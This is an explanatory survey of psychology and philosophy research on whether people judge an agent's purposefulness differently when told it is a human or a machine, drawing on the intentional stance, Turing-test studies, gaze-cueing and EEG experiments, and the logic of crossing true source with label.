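# Prejudice against machine agents: how knowing what an agent is made of affects judgments of its agency

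## What it means to judge agency by substrate

People often judge whether the things around them act on purpose. Most of these judgments rest on behaviour. For example, people assume that a cat scratching at a door wants to come in, but they don't assume this of a branch scratching at a window. The judge often also knows what kind of thing it is, and that knowledge may change the judgment even when the behaviour is the same. Psychologists and philosophers have studied this possibility by comparing humans and machines in particular. An agent's substrate is the material that carries out its processes, such as neurons or silicon. Prejudice against machine agents, if it exists, means denying that a machine acts on purpose because of its substrate, when the same evidence would be enough to attribute purpose to a human.

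Suppose a dot on a hospital's electronic floor plan marks a tray of blood samples on its way to the laboratory. The dot moves down a corridor, stops at a closed fire door, waits ten seconds, turns back, takes the lift and reaches the laboratory by way of the floor below. A viewer who is told that a porter is carrying the tray will probably say that the porter saw the closed door and decided to go round because the samples were urgent. A viewer who is told that a delivery robot is carrying it may say instead that a sensor detected an obstacle and the software computed another route. Plenty of people would readily say that the porter went round in order to deliver the samples but hesitate to say the same of the robot, even though the dot moved in the same way.

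A label is what the viewer is told about the source of the behaviour, and it may be true or false. The label effect is the change in judgment that the label alone produces when the behaviour stays the same. A label effect need not be a prejudice, since the viewer who hesitates may have relevant knowledge about delivery robots. It also matters exactly what she hesitates to attribute to the robot.

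### Three strengths of agency

In its weakest useful sense, agency is the capacity to select actions in pursuit of goals. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton divide it further. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities:

- representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours
- having goals and directing resources towards them
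- assigning expected values to behaviours
- choosing and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring them
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
- doing all this more or less without outside control

Each capacity comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile rather than a single rank. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a similarly low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to agency. They deny it to a grain of sand in a current, even if the sand traces the same path as the larva, because nothing in the sand organises the movement around a task.

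To act for reasons, an agent must also be able to treat a consideration as counting for or against an action, and to judge its own conduct by a standard. Beyond their seven capacities, Chai and Railton list logical reasoning, self-reflection and self-regulation in the light of norms as parts of more sophisticated agency. A porter who takes a detour because the samples are urgent, and who could defend that choice to a supervisor, is acting for reasons.

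Moral responsibility requires still more, because a responsible agent can properly be blamed or punished. A three-year-old pursues goals and can often give a reason for what she does, but no court would try her.

Ordinary people seem to distinguish at least the weakest of these senses from the strongest. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans each rated 13 entities from a pool of 26, 14 of which were AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. For agency, they rated how far the entity could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve moral responsibility for a bad outcome. Among the AI systems, Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, ranked highest on agency but relatively low on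 moral agency. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car ranked highest on moral agency, level with a chimpanzee but below a corporation and an adult human. The car's score calls for some caution, because the question about harming a person may have measured how easily participants could picture a car doing so. Even so, the two rankings differ, so a finding that people "deny agency to machines" is hard to interpret without knowing which sense they had in mind. It is clearest to use "agency" alone for goal-directed choice and to name the stronger senses in full.

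### Agency and experience

None of these senses of agency refers to feeling. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that people judge agency and feeling separately. Visitors to the study's website compared 13 characters two at a time, for a total of 78 pairs, and each survey dealt with one mental capacity or one personal judgment. A respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain. The other characters included a frog, an infant, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and the sociable robot Kismet. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to compute each character's average on each of 18 capacities. They then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings.

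Respondents' ratings varied along two dimensions, Experience and Agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. Respondents rated God high on Agency and low on Experience. According to Ladak and colleagues, respondents rated the robot Kismet between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old on Agency, and about level with the dead woman on Experience.

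The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with Agency but only 0.22 with Experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. People who think a machine lacks agency are therefore inclined to excuse it, while people who think it lacks experience are inclined to leave it unprotected, and a person can easily hold one view without the other. Substratism, giving a being less moral worth because its substrate is not biological, differs from both views because it is a judgment about value.

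Two features of the study limit what it can show about machines. First, the Agency factor covers more than goal-directed choice. Gray and colleagues report Agency loadings, which measure how closely each capacity follows the factor, of 0.93 for telling right from wrong and 0.82 for planning. Desire, which a goal-seeker might be expected to need, fell mainly under Experience, perhaps because the survey described it as "longing or hoping for things". A low Agency score for a robot could therefore reflect doubts about its ability to tell right from wrong more than doubts about its ability to plan. Second, the characters came with different descriptions. Respondents read that the robot Kismet signals through gaze, posture and vocal babbles, and that Todd Billingsly is a thirty-year-old accountant in New York. The ratings show how people rank kinds of being, but they cannot isolate the effect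 of a label because the study did not hold behaviour fixed while changing the label.

### The intentional stance

The intentional stance, named by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a way of predicting behaviour without referring to substrate. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts it with two other stances. Someone taking the physical stance works out an object's physical constitution and applies the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the object will behave as designed. For example, anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips.

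To take the intentional stance, we first decide to treat the object as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. In the hospital, whether the carrier is the porter or the robot, we predict that it will take the lift because it wants the samples to reach the laboratory and believes that the door is shut and that the lift offers a way round.

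The intentional stance works on people, most mammals, clams and chess computers. It even works a little on lightning. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett rules out the lectern in his lecture hall, because the stance gives the audience no predictive power they lacked before. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, it will stay where it is, but the audience already expected that. The stance helps much more with a chess opponent, since it cuts a long list of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen serious ones.

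Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. He holds that adopting the stance is a free choice, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. He admits that the argument had won few converts, and one can use the stance without accepting the argument. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can think of a car as having a mind of its own while also holding that real mental states may require a brain. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, explains that on Dennett's view, two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them thinks those states exist.

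This makes experiments harder to interpret. A participant who says that the robot "wanted" to avoid the door has used the language of the intentional stance, but a researcher has to find out separately whether she thinks anything in the robot corresponds to that word. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, a paper on method, argues that scientific discussions of such talk tend to conflate the stance with folk psychology (the everyday theory of why people act) and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states).

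### What "it is a machine" conveys

The word "robot" conveyed several things to the viewer of the floor plan. It indicated a substrate of chips and motors. It also hinted at a functional organisation, meaning the way a system's parts process information and produce behaviour, whatever they are made of. It brought to mind an appearance, perhaps a box on wheels, and suggested that a program, not a person, was in control.

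Any of these can vary while the others stay the same. Two robots with identical chips may run different programs, one following a fixed list of routes and the other comparing alternatives as it moves. The same route-planning procedure could in principle run on gears. A humanoid body can house either program. A technician may also be steering the robot remotely, in which case its behavior reflects her purposes.

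Dennett's thermostat example shows how much organisation matters. An ordinary thermostat has so few connections with the world that, with different attachments, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" that the room is cold amounts to very little. Dennett then imagines adding an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the inner structure more complex and ties the device's states more closely to this room and its heating, but he never needs to specify a change of material. The example does not refute those biological accounts of agency that hold that material or life matters in its own right, but it does show how much changes of organisation alone can strengthen the case for attributing beliefs to a device.

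An experimenter who replaces "human" with "robot" in a story therefore changes participants' beliefs about four things. If their judgments change, that is a label effect, but more work is needed to trace it to the substrate. For example, a viewer who hears "robot" and assumes the agent follows a fixed list of routes is guessing about how it is organised. Her guess may be wrong, but it need not reflect a prejudice against silicon.

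The terms used in research on virtual characters can mislead readers. Researchers commonly call an on-screen figure an "agent" if a computer runs it and an "avatar" if a human controls it. The Threshold Model of Social Influence, one of the theories tested in *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010), treats "agency" as a scale with computer-run figures at the low end and human-controlled figures at the high end. An agent therefore has low agency by definition, regardless of what it can do. This scale also reverses the functional sense of agency, because an avatar has no autonomy of its own and moves only as its user directs.

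The findings are usable if "perceived agency" is read as who people think is in control. Von der Pütten and colleagues varied whether participants believed a computer or a person controlled the figure they faced and, separately, whether the figure showed listening behaviour. The belief barely affected how participants evaluated the figure or behaved towards it, while the listening behaviour affected both. Felnhofer and colleagues later pooled 20 studies with 911 participants in immersive virtual reality. Participants who believed in a human controller reported a stronger sense of social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations, and evaluated the figure more favourably, by 0.30. Their behaviour towards it did not differ. The conclusion that deliberate responses "depend on perceived agency" leaves open whether participants thought the computer-run figure could pursue goals.

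"Sense of agency" is another misleading term. *Social Agency as a continuum* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects, as when someone presses a switch and the light comes on. A change in that feeling is not a judgment about anyone else's agency.

### Three separate questions

Researchers can test whether the label alone changes judgments by showing people the same behaviour under two labels. They can also collect blind judgments by withholding the label, as Alan Turing proposed in his test of machine intelligence.

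It is harder to tell whether a shift is an error, because that requires a standard for what the judge should have concluded from what she knew. If nearly all delivery robots in the hospital follow fixed routes, the viewer's hesitation is reasonable even if this robot is an exception. Whether the robot is an agent depends on facts about the robot, so viewers could not settle the question even if they all agreed.

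The answers can combine in any way. Someone who denies agency to every machine out of contempt is correct that pocket calculators have none. Viewers who see purpose in the dot under both labels show no label effect, but they may still be wrong about the robot every time.

Errors in judging agency can also concern humans and natural phenomena. Dennett, developing an objection by Robert Nozick, imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. He argues that they miss something objective, because countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, and only the intentional stance identifies what those movements have in common. He adds an Earthling who disguises himself as a Martian and relies on the aliens' "species-chauvinism" to pass as a thinking being. The Martians under-attribute agency, since they deny it to humans, who have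 it. Taking the electrician's remark about lightning literally would be over-attribution, because lightning has no agency.

People may over-attribute agency to robots too. In a doctoral dissertation, Zerka (2023) studied the intentionality bias, the tendency to see ambiguous behaviour as deliberate. For ambiguous accidents, she found that the bias was at least as strong for robots as for humans. She suggests that people picture a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. A robot that knocks over a cup may therefore seem to be carrying out an instruction, even though people would call the same act an accident if a person did it. If she is right, labelling an agent a "machine" can lead people to see more purpose in its behaviour as well as less, though some of the purpose they see may be the programmer's.

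## Judging behaviour without knowing its source

To measure how a label affects judgments of behaviour, researchers need to know how people judge the same behaviour without one. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the properties of the thing. He then described a small experiment in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", which is another person working out each move from written rules. Turing had tried a version of this, and he thought the judge might find it hard to tell the two opponents apart. Both opponents are human, so they differ only in how they choose their moves.

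### Hiding the body

Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), extended the experiment from chess to conversation. His imitation game begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and communicates with them by teleprinter. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the now-standard version, the machine competes with a person and the interrogator has to pick out the person.

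The teleprinter separates physical capacities from intellectual ones. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Computers and nervous systems both use electricity, but Turing concluded that this could not matter in theory. His reasons were that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer, would have been entirely mechanical, and that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent.

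A drawback of hiding the body is that it also hides most of what an agent does. In the imitation game, the witnesses may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. A porter, for example, could only talk about delivering blood samples.

Turing also considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a man. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, since his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing called the objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Success therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failure shows little. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would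 have seemed less human.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is a forecast and not the criterion for passing, although people sometimes treat it as the pass mark.

### Intelligence as an "emotional" concept

In the 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes him to mean a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how observers react to it. Colour and beauty are the usual examples. On a response-dependent theory of colour, an object is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that this explains the odd design of the imitation game. If Turing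 had wanted only to measure the machine's behaviour, he could have set it some problems, but he chose to test whether it would fool an interrogator.

Proudfoot denies that this view would let us call anything at all intelligent, because only suitable observers count and Turing also mentioned the properties of the object. But on her reading, no property that a machine has independently of observers, including the computation it performs, can be enough to make it intelligent.

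The 1948 remark also has a plainer reading: Turing may have been describing how mood and training affect people's judgments of intelligence that a thing has or lacks whatever they think. The two readings differ on how labels matter. If intelligence depends partly on the reactions of suitable judges, someone has to decide whether a judge who knows what the machine is made of is still suitable. On the plainer reading, her knowledge can make her judgment better or worse but cannot change what she is judging. Turing was writing about thinking, so neither reading settles whether agency is relative to an observer.

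Turing noticed something close to the label effect. In a discussion in 1952 he said that if we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". His example was a brain, so the impression of thought can vanish even when the substrate stays the same. He also recognised plain prejudice against machines. According to Proudfoot, he used "purely emotional" in a different sense for objections he considered irrational, such as an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He didn't think argument would help with these objections.

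### Interrogators who chose the machine

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator held two typed conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system. After up to five minutes, the interrogator chose which of the two was human. An AI system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator chose it over the person, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

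The AI systems were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The language models all received a basic prompt to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

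| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona chose it as the human almost three times as often as they chose the actual human. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, while that of LLaMa with the persona was significantly above 50% only among the Prolific workers. Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they could tell some machines from people. Without this result, a win rate near 50% could simply mean that they were guessing.

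Jones and Bergen repeated the study with 205 Prolific workers, extending the conversations from five minutes to a fixed fifteen. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over chance was marginal after correction for multiple tests.

It is harder for a machine to pass as human in the three-party format than in a conversation with a single partner. *Who are you?* describes a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot. In a two-party game, a player who assumes that everyone is human lets every bot pass. In the three-party game, she knows that exactly one of her two partners is a machine, and she can compare them directly.

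Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can seem more human than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The interrogators' questions and reasons support this explanation. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human, since a machine should have known the answer.

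The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without any change to the underlying model. The model's ability to select actions in pursuit of goals is unlikely to have doubled with it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

### Judging a partner by its gaze

People also judge humanness from nonverbal behaviour. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues, 2011), participants interacted with a virtual character's face while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. In each round, the participant looked at the character, two squares appeared, and the participant looked at one of them. The character then looked at either the same square or the other one. After six rounds, the participant judged whether a person or a computer program had controlled the character's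 eyes.

A computer controlled the character's gaze every time. The researchers varied only how often the character followed the participant's gaze, from zero to six times out of six, and repeated each of the seven frequencies eight times in random order. To make a human partner believable, they had an accomplice sit at a second eye-tracker behind a room divider.

The behaviour that participants judged to be human depended on what the researchers had told them about this partner. When they believed he knew nothing of their task, they judged the character human more often the more it followed their gaze. When they believed he was trying to help them and that both would earn money for correct answers, they judged it human more often if it always followed their gaze or always looked away than if it did a mixture of the two, because a helpful partner could use either extreme as a signal. When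 they believed he was trying to trick them, the amount of gaze-following had no significant effect.

A character that looked away six times out of six therefore seemed human to people who expected cooperation, and much less so to people who did not. Participants interpreted the same behaviour differently depending on what they believed about the partner's intentions, even though nobody had told them whether a human or a machine was responsible for any particular set of six.

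Some participants said they had counted the responses they expected, so they may have been solving a puzzle without any real impression of another person. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested this by making new groups add up numbers during the interaction. These participants reported fewer deliberate strategies, but their judgments followed much the same patterns for both the uninformed and the cooperative partner. Counting alone probably doesn't explain the results, although the researchers could not rule out some reasoning between the end of an interaction and the button press.

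### What a verdict of "human" leaves open

Interrogators in these tests decide which partner is human, not which is an agent. The answers can differ because both partners, or neither, may be agents. Suppose a viewer of the hospital floor plan has to guess whether the moving dot is a porter or a robot. She might say "robot" because the dot waited at the fire door for exactly ten seconds. She could be right and still think the robot chose the lift in order to deliver the samples.

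Judges also sometimes mistake people for machines. In *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, Lortie and Guitton (2011) studied transcripts from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test, and found nine human participants whom at least one judge had taken for a machine. Judges made this mistake in 16 of the nine participants' 57 conversations (28%). That figure overstates the general error rate, because the study included only people who had been misidentified at least once, and in six other years of the contest no judge took a human for a machine. All nine participants were full agents, even when judges took them for machines.

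The judges asked more questions in conversations where they later judged their partner human, and were more aggressive where they later judged the partner a machine. Lortie and Guitton conclude that the verdict depends partly on the judge. It is unclear from the transcripts whether the judges' behaviour influenced the conversation or was itself a response to an early suspicion about the partner.

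People may also fail to tell machines from humans even when the two behave differently. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two explanations for this failure. The texts may contain no information about their source, or the judge may fail to use the information they contain. The researchers showed more than 3,800 people short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each with one response from a human and one from a GPT model. They measured accuracy with d′, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as a judge gets better at telling the two sources apart. When participants had to find the machine's response, d′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for the more humanlike GPT-5. When they had to find the human's response, d′ was 1.10 if the other response came from GPT-4 and 0.27 if it came from GPT-5.

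Yet the texts still differed. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5, as a judge, reached a d′ of about 2. The human judges missed information that was in the texts, though most of it would be useless for judging agency, since a typing error is little evidence of whether the writer has goals.

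Critics have long complained that the Turing test rewards machines for fooling people. Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that this and several related criticisms misrepresent Turing's argument and come largely from an influential reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. Even if Gonçalves is right about Turing, the interrogator still has to work out which participant is human.

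A blind judgment of agency needs a different question. A researcher could show the dot without a label and ask to what extent its carrier chose the route in order to deliver the samples. The viewer can answer without deciding whether the carrier is a porter or a robot. She may still guess, so the researcher should also ask what she thought it was.

### Crossing two sources with two labels

Blind judgments show how people respond to the behaviour. To find out what the label contributes, researchers can present behaviour from a human and from a machine under both labels. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, explain why researchers need to vary both the true source and the label. If they vary only the source and leave viewers to guess it, they cannot separate the effect of the material from the effect of the guess.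 Varying the label on human-made material alone doesn't show how people respond to machine-made material, including when it carries a human label. Mitrevska and colleagues therefore showed real and AI-generated faces with a human label, an AI label or no label. Von der Pütten's experiment with listening figures similarly varied the label, but varied listening behaviour instead of the true source.

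The simplest version has four cells. In the abbreviations below, the first letter gives the true source and the second gives the label, so HM is the average rating of human behaviour with a machine label.

- Source effect = (HH + HM)/2 − (MH + MM)/2
- Label effect = (HH + MH)/2 − (HM + MM)/2
- Interaction = (HH − HM) − (MH − MM)

The source effect is the difference between ratings of human and machine behaviour, averaged over the labels. The label effect is the difference between ratings of behaviour labelled human and behaviour labelled machine, averaged over the sources. The interaction is the difference between the label's effect on ratings of human behaviour and its effect on ratings of machine behaviour.

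Here is an example with invented numbers. Viewers see a recording of either the porter's or the robot's route, and rate from 0 to 100 to what extent the carrier chose the route in order to deliver the samples.

| Invented mean ratings | Label: human | Label: machine |
|---|---|---|
| Porter's route | 80 | 60 |
| Robot's route | 70 | 40 |

In this example, the porter's route has an average rating of 70 and the robot's 55, so the source effect is 15 points. Routes labelled human average 75 and those labelled machine average 50, so the label effect is 25 points. The machine label lowers the porter's rating by 20 points and the robot's by 30, so the interaction is −10.

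If the researchers had used only truthful labels, they would have compared 80 with 40 and found a gap of 40 points. This gap, HH − MM, equals the source effect plus the label effect, whatever the numbers. The gap between the mislabelled cells, HM − MH, always equals the source effect minus the label effect, which here is 15 − 25 = −10. The researchers can work out each effect from the two gaps together. If they had only the first gap, they could not tell whether the label effect was 25 points, or whether it was zero and the porter's route simply looked 40 points more purposeful.

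The interaction can matter even when the other two effects are zero. If viewers gave 80 to both correctly labelled routes and 40 to both mislabelled ones, the source effect and the label effect would each be zero, but the interaction would be 80. These viewers would be responding to whether the route fits the label. A researcher who reported only the average label effect would wrongly conclude that labels made no difference.

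The source effect also needs careful interpretation because it reflects every difference between the recordings, such as the porter slowing down at corners, and one porter and one robot may not be typical of their kinds. A good experiment would use many recordings of each. The label effect is easier to interpret because viewers judge the same recordings under both labels, but it doesn't show how much each label changed the ratings. To measure that, researchers need a third group of viewers who see no label. If those viewers gave the routes an average of 70, the human label would have raised the average by 5 points and the machine label would have lowered it by 20.

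### Doubted labels and guessed purposes

This arithmetic assumes that people notice the label and believe it, and some do not. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how labels affect judgments of fallacies, checked whether participants had perceived the source as intended. Their accuracy was 87% with a human label, 86% with an AI label and 82% with no stated source. Participants who miss a label reduce its measured effect. If one viewer in eight ignored the labels in the invented example, the observed effect of 25 points would mean an effect of nearly 29 points among the others.

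Doubt causes more trouble when it is concentrated in the mislabelled cells, where the behaviour is most likely to reveal that the label is false. Suppose that half the viewers in these cells see through the label and respond as they would to the true one. The porter's route with a machine label then rises from 60 to 70, and the robot's route with a human label falls from 70 to 55. The label effect drops from 25 points to 12.5, while the source effect rises from 15 to 27.5. Viewers are just as sensitive to labels they believe, but the experiment now seems to show that they respond mainly to the behaviour. Dropping the doubters from the analysis may not fix this, because people who see through a label may differ in other ways from people who accept it.

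Two of the four cells also require researchers to deceive people. Pfeiffer and colleagues did this by scripting a conversation between the experimenter and an accomplice and giving both "players" headphones. They told everyone the truth afterwards, and excluded three participants who had not believed the story. Researchers can sometimes avoid lying by finding a porter and a robot that happened to take the same route at the same speed, so that both labels are true and the behaviour is still identical. But this works only for behaviour that both people and machines produce, which may leave out the most interesting cases.

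Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for. Someone who sees "human" and "machine" labels on alternate recordings can easily work out that the study is about bias, and may adjust her ratings to look fair-minded or to give the expected result. Showing each person only one label makes the purpose harder to guess, but requires more participants. Steps to stop people missing the label make the purpose easier to guess. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), an experiment on written advice, repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot, which also made the label's importance more obvious.

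Mitrevska and colleagues note that most evidence about labels comes from ratings people give after they have finished looking, so it cannot show whether a label changed what people saw or what they were willing to say. They therefore recorded eye movements and the brain's electrical activity while each face was still on the screen. Participants can easily adjust a rating to please a researcher, but they have far less control over their brain's response in the first third of a second.

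## How belief about a partner changes attention and brain activity

People tend to look where others are looking, usually without deciding to. Psychologists have used this habit to test whether a belief about a partner changes attention. Neuroscientists have scanned the brains of people playing games against an opponent they believed to be a person or a computer. In the best of these experiments, only the description of the partner changes, so any difference is a label effect.

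### Following a gaze

In a gaze-cueing experiment, a face appears in the middle of a screen, looking straight ahead. Its eyes then move left or right, and a moment later a target appears on one side. People respond faster when the target appears where the face is looking, even if the gaze doesn't predict the target's location. The gaze-cueing effect is the average response time for targets on the opposite side minus the average for targets on the side the face is looking at.

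In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) showed participants photographs of a woman and of a humanoid robot called EDDIE. Participants pressed a key to show whether they had seen the letter F or T. The face looked towards the letter in a third of the trials, away from it in another third, and straight ahead in the rest.

In the first experiment, 23 people saw both faces and knew only that one was a human and the other a robot. The effect was 14 ms for the woman and 5 ms for the robot. The difference could have been due to the pictures, since a robot's eyes may be harder to read. The second experiment, with 47 new people, used the same photographs but changed the instructions. One group read that a human was controlling the robot's eyes, and the other read that the woman was a human-like mannequin.

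| Instructions | Effect for the woman's face | Effect for the robot's face |
|---|---|---|
| A human; a robot | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human; a robot with human-controlled eyes | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| A human-like mannequin; a robot | 4 ms | 4 ms |

The difference in results came almost entirely from the instructions rather than the face. The paper gives an effect size of 0.02 for the instructions in the second experiment, but this is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic, F(1, 45) = 11.087, implies a partial eta squared of 11.087/(11.087 + 45), or about 0.20. A third experiment, in which participants reported where the letter was instead of which letter it was, produced the same pattern.

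Wiese and colleagues conclude that gaze-following has two parts. A reflex that works for any pair of eyes contributes 4 or 5 ms, and the belief that a person controls the eyes adds about 10 ms. They suggest that a person may look at something to show it to us, whereas a machine's eye movements have no such purpose.

However, people followed the robot's gaze most when they were told that a human controlled its eyes, and none of the instructions described a robot that chose for itself where to look. The experiment therefore shows that a mechanical face doesn't hinder gaze following if people believe a person is in control, but not how they would respond to a machine they considered an agent in its own right. Participants also weren't wrong to pay less attention to the mannequin, because the gaze carried no information about the letter under any of the instructions.

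Belief can affect movement in a similar way. People move an arm from side to side less accurately while watching someone else's arm move up and down. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) describes an experiment in which Stanley and colleagues replaced the other person with a moving dot. The dot's speed varied either as a living thing's would or in a way that would be implausible for one. This loss of accuracy depended on whether participants thought the dot showed human or computer-generated movement, not on how the dot actually moved.

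### A tenth of a second after the letter

In *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information*, Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues (2014) recorded the brain's electrical activity during a gaze-cueing task, because response times cannot show at what stage belief makes a difference. They focused on the P1, a positive voltage at the back of the head that peaks about 120 ms after something appears. The P1 is larger when a person is already attending to where it appears.

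Their second experiment used only the robot's face. Each participant completed two sessions, one after reading that the eye movements were pre-programmed and one after reading that a human was controlling them in real time. The researchers told everyone that the gaze would not predict where the letter appeared. In the 23 people they analysed, when participants had been told a human controlled the gaze, the P1 was larger for letters on the looked-at side (1.48 microvolts) than for letters on the opposite side (1.27). When they had been told it was pre-programmed, the P1 was slightly smaller on the looked-at side (1.41 against 1.53). The effect of the gaze differed by 0.33 microvolts between the two beliefs (p = .008).

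Wykowska and colleagues describe this as an influence on early sensory processing, where "early" means soon after the letter appeared. By then participants had been looking at the face for almost a second and a half and had known the story since the session began, so the belief had plenty of time to direct their attention. So the result doesn't mean that the brain recognises an agent within a tenth of a second.

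The evidence is also fairly weak. The rise in the P1 for the human-controlled gaze only just reached significance on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The gain in response time was 3 ms, much less than in the earlier study. The researchers expected a similar pattern in the N1, a negative voltage that follows the P1, but did not find it. In their first experiment, which compared the woman's face with the robot's, they analysed data from only 13 people. Belief and gaze interacted there too, but the separate comparisons for each face were only marginally significant.

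### Partners who look back

In *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions*, Caruana, Spirou and Brock (2017) studied a game in which a participant and an on-screen character searched separate rows of houses for a burglar. Whoever found the burglar had to make eye contact with the other and then look back at the right house. An eye-tracker let the character respond to the participant's gaze. A computer always controlled the character, but half of the 48 students believed that "Alan", a colleague of the experimenter, was controlling it from the next room. In a control version of the game, the character's eyes stayed closed and participants followed dots and arrows instead.

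Belief changed what students did when they found the burglar themselves. Those who thought they were playing with Alan looked at the burglar longer before turning back to their partner than they did in the control version. The other group showed no such difference. The first group was also more likely to look back at the burglar too soon, before Alan had met their eyes. Caruana and colleagues think these students expected a person to understand what a long look or a quick glance back and forth meant.

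The researchers had also predicted a difference between the groups when the character found the burglar. In earlier studies people had responded more slowly to a partner's gaze than to an arrow, apparently because they had to work out whether each glance was a signal. If so, gaze should have slowed people less when they knew that the partner had no intentions, but the data did not show this (p = .133). Both groups had to tell the character's signals from his searching glances, whatever they thought was producing them. The Alan group was faster overall, including with arrows, which suggests that these students were trying harder, and some participants said they hadn't wanted to let their partner down.

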